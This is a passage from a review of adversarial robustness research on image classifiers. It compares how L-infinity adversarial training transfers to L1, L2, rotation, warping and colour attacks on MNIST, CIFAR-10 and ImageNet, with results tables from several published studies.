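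On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained models on L-infinity noise with a radius of 4/255, half the usual size, and on L1 noise with a radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8.

| Trained on | Clean images | L-infinity, 4/255 | L1, 2000/255 | Union of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |

The transfer gap for L1 is 49.8 points (66.2 − 16.4). The L-infinity-trained model's union accuracy equals its L1 accuracy, so an attacker who already uses the L1 attacks would not fool the model on any more images by adding the L-infinity attacks.

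Here L-infinity training provides some L1 robustness, since the undefended model scores zero. The L1-trained model also does far better under L-infinity attacks than its MNIST counterpart, scoring only 17.6 points below the L-infinity-trained model. The small L-infinity radius is probably part of the reason, because the gap was wider in later tests at 8/255.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

Testing only with PGD would have led to the opposite conclusion about L2 noise, that the L-infinity-trained MNIST model is more robust than the one trained on L2 noise. Tramèr and Boneh ran several attacks on each model, and under L2 PGD the L-infinity-trained model scored 78.1%, while the L2-trained model scored 74.7%.

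The next test used the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave it mislabelled. This attack reduced the L-infinity-trained model's accuracy to 14.0%. The L1 results had the same pattern, with accuracy of 66.9% under a gradient-based attack and 15.0% under a gradient-free one.

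The explanation lies in the network's first layer. Most of its filters have very small weights, but three have a single large weight each and respond only when a pixel's brightness passes a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh write these filters as

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\alpha\,(x-0.3)\right) \quad\text{or}\quad z=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\alpha\,(x-0.7)\right)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Take a filter with α = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3. For a black pixel (x = 0), its output is 0. The output stays at 0 as the pixel brightens to 0.3, and then climbs, reaching 0.3 when the pixel is at 0.8.

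Thresholding is an effective defence against L-infinity noise of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are either black or white, and the attacker can only raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7. Neither change crosses a threshold, so the output of the strong filters hardly changes.

L1 and L2 attackers can push a black pixel well past 0.3 and switch a filter on. But PGD chooses which pixels to change using the gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change. A very small change to a black pixel has no effect on the filter, so the gradient through it is exactly zero and doesn't show which pixels would cause an error if moved further. When Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around individual images, they found flat stretches and sudden jumps. A gradient-free attack can find the jumps because it does not depend on the slope.

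The L-infinity results for the same model are still sound, because attacks inside the L-infinity ball never reach the jumps. Gradient-free L-infinity attacks were weaker than PGD: the model's accuracy was 98.5% under them and 91.1% under PGD. The masking affects only attacks the model was not trained against, so it is especially misleading in tests of transfer.

Croce and Hein later repeated the MNIST comparison with a different network and the full AutoAttack suite, which includes a gradient-free attack. Their L-infinity-trained models averaged 90.0% accuracy under L-infinity noise, 8.4% under L2 and 6.0% under L1. Models trained on L2 and L1 noise scored 70.7% and 77.2% on their own norms, so the L-infinity-trained models trailed them by slightly more than in the earlier study.

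There is no sign of the same problem on CIFAR-10, where gradient-based attacks reduced the L-infinity-trained model's accuracy to below 20%, while the gradient-free L1 attack left it at 52.7%. Photographs contain many intermediate brightness values, so simple thresholds are probably a less effective defence.

### Why L1 noise needs its own attacks

Even without gradient masking, ordinary PGD is a poor test of L1 robustness. At each step, PGD moves in the direction that increases the loss fastest for a given step size, and that direction depends on the norm. For L-infinity, it changes every value by the same amount. For L2, it changes each value in proportion to its effect on the loss. For L1, it changes only the value with the largest gradient.

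An L1 version of PGD changes one value per step, so the 20 steps of a typical training attack could alter at most 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The elastic-net attack is much stronger but too slow for training, since Sharma and Chen ran it for nine rounds of 1,000 steps on each image.

Tramèr and Boneh designed a faster attack called Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE). Each step works as follows.

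1. **Gradient.** The attack computes how strongly each value affects the loss.
2. **Selection.** It keeps a small share of the values, those with the largest gradients. With a share of 1%, this is about 31 values on CIFAR-10. It skips any value that is already at 0 or 1 and would have to go further.
3. **Update.** It moves all the selected values by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the loss.
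4. **Projection.** If the total change now exceeds the L1 radius, it shrinks the change until it fits.

When Tramèr and Boneh kept the share of values constant during training, the model overfitted to that version of the attack and did not become robust to L1 noise in general. They solved this by drawing the share at random, between 0.5% and 20%, each time they ran the attack. SLIDE reduced the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 19.4%, close to the 17.6% left by the elastic-net attack.

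On undefended networks, SLIDE also clearly outperformed the L1 attack that Kang and colleagues used in their study of transfer. That attack's steps keep shrinking, so its result depends largely on the first few. Some of the L1 accuracies in the Kang study may therefore be too high.

SLIDE can waste part of its L1 budget because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. For example, if it counts an increase of 0.5 towards its budget for a pixel at 0.9, the pixel can rise by only 0.1 and the other 0.4 is wasted. Croce and Hein's L1 version of APGD, the step-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack, avoids this. As Scionis and colleagues describe it, the attack projects exactly onto the set of changes that satisfy both the L1 radius and the pixel limits. It also adjusts how many values it changes as the search goes on.

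An attack can succeed far less often if it ignores a limit during the search. Shirian and colleagues ran an L1 attack without their limit on single values and cut the large changes down afterwards. It succeeded up to 88 percentage points less often than when it worked within the limit from the start.

Better attacks have lowered some published accuracy figures. Maini, Wong and Kolter reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for a CIFAR-10 model trained on all three norms, but Croce and Hein measured 41.4% when they retested it with APGD. Any L1 accuracy reported before 2021, when this version of APGD appeared, is probably an overestimate.

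### Cross-norm results on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein used these stronger attacks to compare models trained on each norm at the usual radii: 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. They trained a small network (ResNet-18) and a larger one (WideResNet-28-10) from scratch, several times for each norm. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Network and training | Clean images | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
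|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-18, L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-18, L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity | 82.6 | 52.0 | 59.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, L2 | 88.2 | 35.9 | 70.9 | 36.1 | 31.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, L1 | 83.7 | 30.7 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 30.7 |

For the small network, the transfer gap is 9.0 points under L2 noise and 53.2 under L1 noise. For the larger one, the gaps are 11.2 and 52.5. Tramèr and Boneh found almost the same L1 gap with a different network, smaller radii and weaker attacks, so the L1 gap does not seem to depend on the details of one experiment.

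L-infinity training also gives the lowest union accuracy of the three training methods. The L-infinity-trained models score best on their own norm, but an attacker who can choose any of the three norms will choose L1 and succeed on more than 90% of images. Models trained on L2 or L1 noise have no weakness this extreme, and the L1-trained models even resist L2 noise better than the L-infinity-trained models do.

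Geometry helps explain why L2 noise is easier to resist than L1 noise. Croce and Hein treat L2 as intermediate between L-infinity and L1. The L-infinity and L1 balls together cover an L2 ball of radius 0.22, less than half the usual radius. But a linear classifier that resists every change in both balls also resists every blend of those changes, and the blends cover an L2 ball of radius about 0.6. Much of the L2 ball therefore consists of mixtures of dense, small changes and sparse, large ones, and L-infinity training prepares a model for the dense part. Deep networks are only roughly linear near an image, but networks that Croce and Hein trained on L-infinity and L1 noise alone resisted L2 noise nearly as well as networks trained on it.

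An L-infinity-trained model with a poor L1 score can still learn L1 robustness. Croce and Hein took a very large L-infinity-trained network (WideResNet-70-16) that scored 65.6% under L-infinity attacks, 66.9% under L2 and 8.1% under L1. After they fine-tuned it on L1 attacks for just three epochs, or passes through the training images, its L1 accuracy rose to 70.2% and its L-infinity accuracy fell to 33.9%. The L1 transfer gap was 62.1 points. Fine-tuning on L2 attacks instead raised L2 accuracy to 80.0%, a gap of 13.1 points.

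More recently, Scionis and colleagues tested a wider range of models by running AutoAttack on published CIFAR-10 defences at the same three radii, with 1,000 images per norm.

| Models | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven trained on L-infinity noise | 51.0–67.8 | 58.4–71.1 | 4.7–16.5 |
| Four trained on L2 noise | 29.6–44.1 | 70.3–77.1 | 26.2–43.1 |
| One trained on L1 noise | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

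The first row leaves out one L-infinity-trained defence that scored zero on all three norms. The group also does not include the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard, from Bartoldson and colleagues.

Among the eleven, models with higher L-infinity accuracy tend to have higher L2 accuracy too, but L1 accuracy does not follow this pattern. The two models with the lowest L-infinity accuracy, 51.0% and 51.1%, have the lowest and highest L1 accuracy, 4.7% and 16.5%. The two with the highest L-infinity accuracy, both at 67.8%, have L1 accuracies of 10.3% and 11.3%. Higher scores on the standard leaderboard are therefore very weak evidence of L1 robustness.

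Most of these models differ in architecture and training data as well as in norm. Two allow a cleaner comparison because both are ResNet-18 networks trained by the same researchers. The one trained on L-infinity noise scores 57.6% under L-infinity attacks, 65.7% under L2 and 5.3% under L1. The one trained on L2 noise scores 44.1% under L-infinity attacks, 77.1% under L2 and 43.1% under L1. Its accuracy is therefore 13.5 points lower under L-infinity attacks and 37.8 points higher under L1 attacks.

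Stronger attacks would probably not change these figures much. When Scionis and colleagues also attacked the models with their own, larger collection of methods, the L1 accuracy of the eleven L-infinity-trained models fell by at most 1.3 points.

### ImageNet, and how much depends on the radius

L-infinity-trained ImageNet models also do badly under L1 attacks, but their L2 robustness varies more. Croce and Hein tested several models against attacks with an L-infinity radius of 4/255, an L2 radius of 2 and an L1 radius of 255. They also fine-tuned copies of each model on L2 or L1 attacks for one epoch to estimate how robust the same network could have been to those attacks. DeiT-S and XCiT-S are vision transformers, while ResNet-50 is an older convolutional design.

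| Model | L-infinity | L2 | L2 after fine-tuning on L2 | L1 | L1 after fine-tuning on L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.8 | 17.7 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| DeiT-S | 35.6 | 40.1 | 46.1 | 3.1 | 30.1 |
| XCiT-S | 41.7 | 45.3 | 51.4 | 2.7 | 33.9 |

The L1 gap is between 27 and 31 points for all three models. The L2 gap is about 6 points for the two transformers but 23.8 for the ResNet-50. The models' training also differed, so the table does not show that the transformer design caused the smaller L2 gap.

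At other radii, L2 attacks can be harder to resist than L1 attacks. Scionis and colleagues tested ten L-infinity-trained ImageNet models with an L2 radius of 3 and an L1 radius of 40. All ten were less accurate under L2 perturbations than under L1 perturbations. Their accuracies ranged from 1.4% to 34.3% under L2 and from 1.7% to 40.9% under L1.

The radii account for much of this reversal. An ImageNet picture at the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an L1 attacker spreads a budget of 40 evenly over 178 or more of them, the change also fits inside the L2 ball of radius 3. The L2 attacker can therefore copy nearly everything the L1 attacker does, and can also make many changes that the L1 attacker can't. With Croce and Hein's radii, the L1 attacker would have to spread the budget over more than 16,000 values for the change to fit inside the L2 ball. On CIFAR-10, with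 radii of 12 and 0.5, it would have to use at least 576 of the 3,072 values. L1 noise is the main weakness of L-infinity-trained models at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, but a different choice of radii can make L2 noise more damaging.

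## Does it help against rotations, translations and warping?

L-infinity training gives an image classifier almost no protection against an attacker who rotates and shifts the picture. When the attacker can rotate it by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width, L-infinity-trained models correctly label at most 1.2% of MNIST digits and 6–19% of CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on the same attack correctly label about 95–98% on MNIST and 69–83% on CIFAR-10. L-infinity training protects better against smooth warping, but warping still fools L-infinity-trained models far more often than small noise does.

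### The rotation-translation attack

Spatial attacks move image content instead of adding noise to it. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied one of the simplest, which rotates the picture around its centre and then shifts it. They revised the paper in 2019, and the figures below come from the revision. The attack has three parameters: the angle θ, the horizontal shift δu and the vertical shift δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

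$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u \qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v$$

For example, take a pixel 10 places to the right of the centre, at (10, 0). A 30-degree rotation moves it to (8.7, 5), and a horizontal shift of 3 pixels then takes it to (11.7, 5). Such positions usually fall between pixels, so the program blends the brightness of the four nearest ones. It fills the empty corners and edges with black.

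Rotations, translations and warping take an image far outside the Lp balls. Suppose the left half of a 32 × 32 colour picture is black and the right half is white. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right turns one white column black, which changes 96 values (32 pixels with three colour values each) from the maximum to the minimum.

| Norm | Size of the one-pixel shift | Usual CIFAR-10 radius | Ratio |
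|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.031 | 32 |
| L2 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 20 |
| L1 | 96 | 12 | 8 |

The conclusion also holds for most photographs, which have softer edges. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, rotated, shifted and rescaled every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured how far each result was from the original in all three norms. All the altered images were too far from the originals to count as valid attacks under the Lp threat models, so L-infinity training never includes images like them.

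### Testing every combination

Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts to about 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, to keep the altered images similar to the originals. They then ran a grid search over every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles. They counted an image as correctly classified only if the model labeled all 775 versions correctly.

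For comparison, they trained other models on the attack itself. A grid search at every training step would have taken too long, so they used a faster "worst-of-10" method, which applies ten random transformations to each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last three columns are all grid searches.

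| Dataset and training | Clean images | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31 | 89.80 | 70.98 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.65 | 34.13 | 72.03 | 1.20 |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.48 | 99.01 | 98.62 | 97.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.21 | 59.02 | 20.98 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34 | 83.01 | 81.82 | 69.17 |

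The transfer gap for the full attack is 96.1 points on MNIST (97.32 − 1.20) and 63.2 on CIFAR-10 (69.17 − 6.02). Both are larger than the L1 gaps, which were about 66 to 71 points on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

The gap is larger for shifts on MNIST (64.9 points, compared with 26.6 for rotations) but larger for rotations on CIFAR-10 (60.8 points, compared with 24.0 for shifts). This is probably partly because standard CIFAR-10 training includes random crops, which shift the picture slightly. When Engstrom and colleagues removed the crops from ordinary training, accuracy under shifts fell from 66.17% to 46.07%. Rotations also move the outer parts of a picture much further than the shifts do. A pixel at the edge of a CIFAR-10 image, 16 pixels from the centre, moves about 8 pixels in a 30-degree rotation.

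The attack works even when it can't push part of the object out of the frame. The team added a black border to the CIFAR-10 images so that no transformation could cut anything off, and retrained the ordinary model on them. Its accuracy under attack was still only 6.55%.

A single random rotation and shift, instead of all 775 tries, is enough to reduce the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 80.21% to 58.33%. Pictures of slightly tilted or off-centre objects are common, so this weakness matters even when nobody is attacking the classifier.

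### Why gradient attacks miss the problem

PGD, the standard tool for finding L-infinity attacks, can also search for rotations. Because the transformation is differentiable, PGD can compute how the loss changes with each of the three parameters and adjust them to increase the loss. Engstrom and colleagues ran 200 steps per image and compared the results with ten random tries and with the full grid.

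| Dataset and training | 200 gradient steps | Ten random tries | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |

Ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps in every row. The gradient attack alone would put the L-infinity-trained MNIST model's robust accuracy at 81.23%, but the true figure is 1.20% or less. The gradient attack also ranks the models incorrectly on both datasets. It makes the L-infinity-trained model look slightly better than the ordinary one on MNIST and much worse on CIFAR-10, and the grid search reverses both rankings.

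The cause is the shape of the loss. When the team plotted it against angle and shift for individual images, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient attack climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fool a classifier are often scattered, so it may misclassify an image at 8 degrees, get it right at 12 and misclassify it again at 20.

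The search works much better inside the L-infinity ball, where Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from 100,000 starting points. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to the small number of parameters in rotations and translations. An attacker who can change thousands of pixel values can nearly always find a way to increase the loss further, whereas one with three parameters easily gets stuck at a local maximum.

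Having only three parameters also makes the grid search possible. It needs 775 runs of the network per image and no gradients, so even an attacker who can see only the classifier's predictions can use it. A grid search over pixel values would be infeasible, since five settings for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values would give 5<sup>3072</sup> combinations.

Even a grid search can miss transformations that lie between its points. In *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017), a workshop version of the study, Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues attacked the public MNIST models of Mądry and colleagues with a finer grid of 4,900 settings. The L-infinity-trained model labelled 0.00% of the digits correctly, and the ordinary model 0.01%.

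### Does L-infinity training make spatial robustness worse?

L-infinity-trained models clearly do much worse under rotations than models trained on rotations. It is less clear whether they also do worse than models with no adversarial training. Three teams tested this with the same limits, rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to 3 pixels.

| Study | Dataset | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | Spatial training | Transfer gap |
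|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | MNIST | 26.0 | 1.2 | 97.3 | 96.1 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST | 0.0 | 0.2 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| Rowe and colleagues | MNIST | 0.2 | 0.6 | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 69.2 | 63.2 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| Rowe and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 25.9 | 18.5 | 82.0 | 63.5 |

The transfer gaps agree well. The effect of L-infinity training compared with ordinary training does not.

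On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues report 26.0% for ordinary training, while the other ordinary models, including the one in the workshop version, scored 0.2% or less. The network is a more likely explanation than a coarse grid, because Rowe and colleagues used an even coarser grid, with 300 settings, and still brought their ordinary model down to 0.2%. For the revised study, Engstrom and colleagues built a fully convolutional network, which averages its final features over all positions in the image, so shifting a digit should change the output less. This network had some spatial robustness to lose, and L-infinity training removed nearly all of it. In the other tests, both models were already close to zero.

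On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training raised accuracy by about 3 points in two studies and lowered it by 7 in the third. Network size is unlikely to fully explain the difference, since Tramèr and Boneh used a wide ResNet, as did Rowe and colleagues, and the two teams found opposite effects. Tramèr and Boneh trained at 4/255, half the usual radius, while Rowe and colleagues used a coarser grid and a different training method, TRADES, whose loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another for keeping the output stable under attack. None of the three teams varied these choices one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. A change of 3 to 7 points is small compared with a transfer gap of more than 60.

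In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained networks at progressively larger L-infinity radii and measured the "rate of invariance", the share of test images whose predicted label stays the same after a random rotation or shift. The rate fell as the radius grew. This happened on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with several network designs and with both PGD training and TRADES.

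This is the broadest evidence that L-infinity training harms spatial robustness, but the harm may be small in practice. The rate of invariance counts changes to wrong predictions as well as to right ones. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* shows the same trend in accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network. For another, a VGG-16, Kamath and colleagues report accuracy under random rotations of up to 180 degrees:

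| Training of the VGG-16 network | Clean images | L-infinity, 8/255 | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89 | 0.05 | 33.99 |
| L-infinity | 80.08 | 44.88 | 33.07 |
| Ordinary, with random rotations | 85.00 | 0.00 | 83.78 |
| L-infinity, with random rotations | 54.60 | 32.79 | 53.69 |
| Random rotations first, L-infinity afterwards | 81.03 | 45.80 | 33.19 |
| L-infinity first, random rotations afterwards | 85.46 | 0.00 | 83.99 |

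L-infinity training lowered accuracy under rotation by less than one point, about as much as the results varied between runs. Adding random rotations to the training images raised that accuracy by 50 points in ordinary training and by 21 in L-infinity training.

The last two rows show that the network keeps only the robustness it learned last. A model trained on random rotations loses nearly all the benefit if it is then trained on L-infinity noise without rotations, and training in the reverse order eliminates its L-infinity robustness. This is direct evidence that the two kinds of training conflict. A network can learn both at once, but in this experiment its L-infinity robustness was 12 points lower and its clean accuracy 25 points lower than with L-infinity training alone.

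The same conflict appears in equivariant networks, which share weights between rotated copies of each filter so that turning the picture affects them less. Kamath and colleagues found that these networks also became more vulnerable to L-infinity noise as they were trained on larger rotations. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) trained networks on worst-case transformations and added a penalty for changing their answers. On CIFAR-10, this gave better spatial robustness than hand-designed equivariant networks.

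Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, report a much larger loss of accuracy from L-infinity training. They averaged accuracy over rotation-translation attacks of several strengths. On CIFAR-10 the ordinary model scored 57.28% and the L-infinity-trained model 18.94%. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, the scores were 49.73% and 21.71%. But their attack follows gradients, and the CIFAR-10 scores resemble the misleading ones Engstrom and colleagues got from a gradient attack (62.69% and 33.24%). A grid search might well have lowered the ordinary model's accuracy to that of the L-infinity-trained model, or below it.

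Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some conflict between L-infinity robustness and robustness to rotations and shifts is unavoidable for simple artificial data, as did Kamath and colleagues. For real images, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that L-infinity training does not provide robustness to these changes and can destroy it where a network already has it.

### Smooth warping

A rotation moves the whole picture by one rule. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave the attacker more freedom by letting every pixel move separately. Their attack assigns each pixel p a small displacement (Δu<sub>p</sub>, Δv<sub>p</sub>), and together these displacements form a flow field f. The attack searches for the flow field that minimises

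$$L_{\text{adv}}(x,f)+\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

The first term falls as the classifier's output moves towards a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. The second adds up the differences in movement between each pixel and its neighbours N(p), which keeps the warp smooth. It is zero when the whole picture shifts together and large when the picture is torn apart. The weight τ, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.05, balances the two terms.

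The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower numbers mean a more robust model. The last column is for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which adds noise, limited here to the L-infinity radius used in training.

| Network | Warping, no defence | Warping, L-infinity-trained | Noise, L-infinity-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.95 | 48.38 | 2.96 |
| MNIST, model B | 99.98 | 49.82 | 3.0 |
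| MNIST, model C | 100.00 | 28.13 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 99.56 | 49.19 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 98.84 | 31.6 | 13.90 |

L-infinity training at least halves the success rate of warping, so it helps far more against warping than against rotations. But warping still succeeds at least twice as often as noise on CIFAR-10, and more than 15 times as often on MNIST.

These rates are hard to compare with other results, partly because the attack penalizes uneven warping but sets no fixed limit on the size of the warp. Xiao and colleagues also did not train a model on warps, so we cannot calculate a transfer gap.

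To test whether people notice the warps, the team showed 93 people an original photograph beside its warped version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Across 2,740 trials, people chose the warped version 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. However, the team had made these images to fool an ImageNet network without adversarial training. Fooling an L-infinity-trained network may take larger and more visible warps.

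L-infinity training probably helps against warping because small warps resemble small noise. If brightness changes by 80 levels from one pixel to the next across an edge, a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes a pixel's value there by 8 levels, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 ball. A shift of a whole pixel would change it by 80.

Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested a version of the flow attack that limits how far each pixel can move but drops the smoothness penalty, and found that it mostly rearranges pixels within small regions. They also trained models on flow and rotation-translation attacks combined. The table shows average accuracy over flow attacks of several strengths.

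| Dataset | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | Spatial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.36 | 38.23 | 27.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.34 | 72.29 | 83.63 |
| Caltech-256 | 34.59 | 87.96 | 88.75 |

On CIFAR-10 the transfer gap is only 11.3 points, and on MNIST the L-infinity-trained model outperforms the spatially trained one. Sun and colleagues also compared which pixels most affect each model's predictions. Models trained on L-infinity noise or flow attacks depended mainly on the outlines of objects, while models trained on rotations and shifts used pixels spread more widely across the picture.

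Accuracy under flow attacks is less certain than accuracy under rotations. A CIFAR-10 flow field has 2,048 parameters, two for each pixel, which is too many for a grid search to check whether the gradient attack missed a flow field that fools the classifier.

### Rotation and noise together

A real attacker could rotate a picture and then add noise to it. Engstrom and colleagues described the combined damage differently in the two versions of their study. In the workshop version, noise alone lowered the accuracy of an L-infinity-trained MNIST model by 2.1%, and random rotations and shifts lowered it by 20%. Together they reduced it by 40%, almost twice the sum of the separate drops. After testing more models and datasets for the revision, the team concluded that the combined drop is roughly equal to that sum.

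Rowe and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of perturbation at full strength. Their attacker first finds the most damaging rotation and shift, then uses an adaptive version of AutoAttack to add L-infinity noise of up to 0.031. Tramèr and Boneh had made their attacker split one allowance between the two kinds of perturbation. Rowe and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because people can't see full-strength noise when it is added to a rotated picture.

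| Training | Noise | Rotation and shift | Whichever works | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 53.01 | 18.51 | 10.55 | 3.52 |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.00 | 81.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The worse of the two for each image | 50.66 | 77.39 | 49.86 | 14.25 |

The L-infinity-trained model has 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 53.01% under the noise it was trained to resist. If the attacker can also rotate the picture first, accuracy falls to 3.52%. The combined loss cannot equal the sum of the separate losses, because 31.9 points from noise and 66.4 from rotation add up to more than the model's clean accuracy.

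The third model was trained against noise and rotations separately. Its union accuracy was 49.86%, but its accuracy under the combined attack was only 14.25%. When Rowe and colleagues alternated between noise, rotations and the combined attack during training, accuracy under the combined attack rose to 35.33%.

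## What happens when the attacker changes colour, weather or content?

L-infinity training gives anything from substantial protection to almost none, depending on how the attacker changes the image. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained models correctly label 51–59% of images after a mild, smooth recolouring, but only about 8% when the attacker can shift every hue freely. On ImageNet, an L-infinity-trained network averages 10% accuracy across eight attacks such as simulated snow and pixelation, while an ordinary network averages 1.6%.

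These attacks fall into three groups:

- Bounded changes apply one kind of effect, such as recolouring, snow or pixelation, up to a set strength. The limit applies to the effect and not to the Lp norm of the pixel changes.
- Semantic edits alter something the picture shows, such as the hair colour in a portrait or the scene behind an animal, while leaving the correct label the same.
- Images made from scratch have no original, because the attacker generates or finds a new picture.

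Researchers do not use these names consistently. *TaFD* (2026), for example, uses "semantic" for any structured change that preserves meaning, including rotations.

### Shifting every hue

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, tested one of the simplest colour attacks. It describes each pixel by its hue (the colour's position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (how bright it is), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack adds the same amount δ<sub>H</sub> to every pixel's hue and the same amount δ<sub>S</sub> to every pixel's saturation, but leaves the value alone:

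$$x_H'=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1 \qquad x_S'=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1) \qquad x_V'=x_V$$

Hue wraps around the colour wheel, and clipping keeps saturation in its valid range. Shifting the hue by a third of the wheel turns pure red into pure green, which changes two of the pixel's three colour values by the full 255 levels. Such a shift therefore moves a brightly coloured picture far outside the L-infinity ball while leaving its shapes the same.

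The attacker makes up to 1,000 random tries per image and stops at the first one that fools the classifier. The first try changes only the hue, and later tries allow increasingly large changes in saturation. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | Clean images | Colour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary | 93.6 | 5.7 |
| Mądry model, L-infinity | 87.3 | 8.4 |
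| VGG16, with random colour shifts | 89.9 | 69.1 |

The transfer gap is 60.7 points, nearly as large as the gap for rotations and shifts on the same dataset. This estimate is rough because the two networks have different designs. The third network also trained on random colour shifts instead of the most damaging ones, so a better reference model might widen the gap.

Hosseini and Poovendran did not test whether people could still recognise the pictures. They relied instead on psychological research showing that people classify objects mainly by shape, and on sample images in which the object remains easy to see.

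L-infinity training may even make a network more sensitive to hue. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compared nine models as the hue of the whole image rotated in steps of 36 degrees, with no attacker choosing the worst angle. The adversarially trained model lost the most accuracy. The paper suggests this is because adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine texture, and so perhaps more on colour. The comparison includes only one adversarially trained model, so it is weak evidence of a general effect.

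### Recolouring with one smooth function

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gave the attacker more freedom over which colours change but less over how far they change. Its attack, ReColorAdv, uses a single function to map every colour in the picture to a new one. Two pixels with the same colour must still match afterwards, so the edges and shading that people use to recognise objects mostly survive.

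The attack defines f on a grid of colours g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub> and so on. It chooses a new colour for each grid point and blends the eight surrounding grid points to recolour anything in between. It looks for the function that minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f,x)+\lambda\sum_{j}\sum_{k\in N(j)}\left\|\left(f(g_j)-g_j\right)-\left(f(g_k)-g_k\right)\right\|_2$$

The first term falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. The second penalises each grid colour for moving differently from its neighbours N(j), so that if green gets lighter, yellow-green does too. Xiao and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep their warps smooth. The attack also sets a hard limit on how far any colour can move. In RGB, this limit is about 25 levels, three times the usual L-infinity radius.

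The main version of the attack uses CIELUV, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. Laidlaw and Feizi trained CIFAR-10 networks on this attack, L-infinity noise of 8/255, Xiao and colleagues' warping attack, and combinations of the three. They also tested a network trained with TRADES on noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

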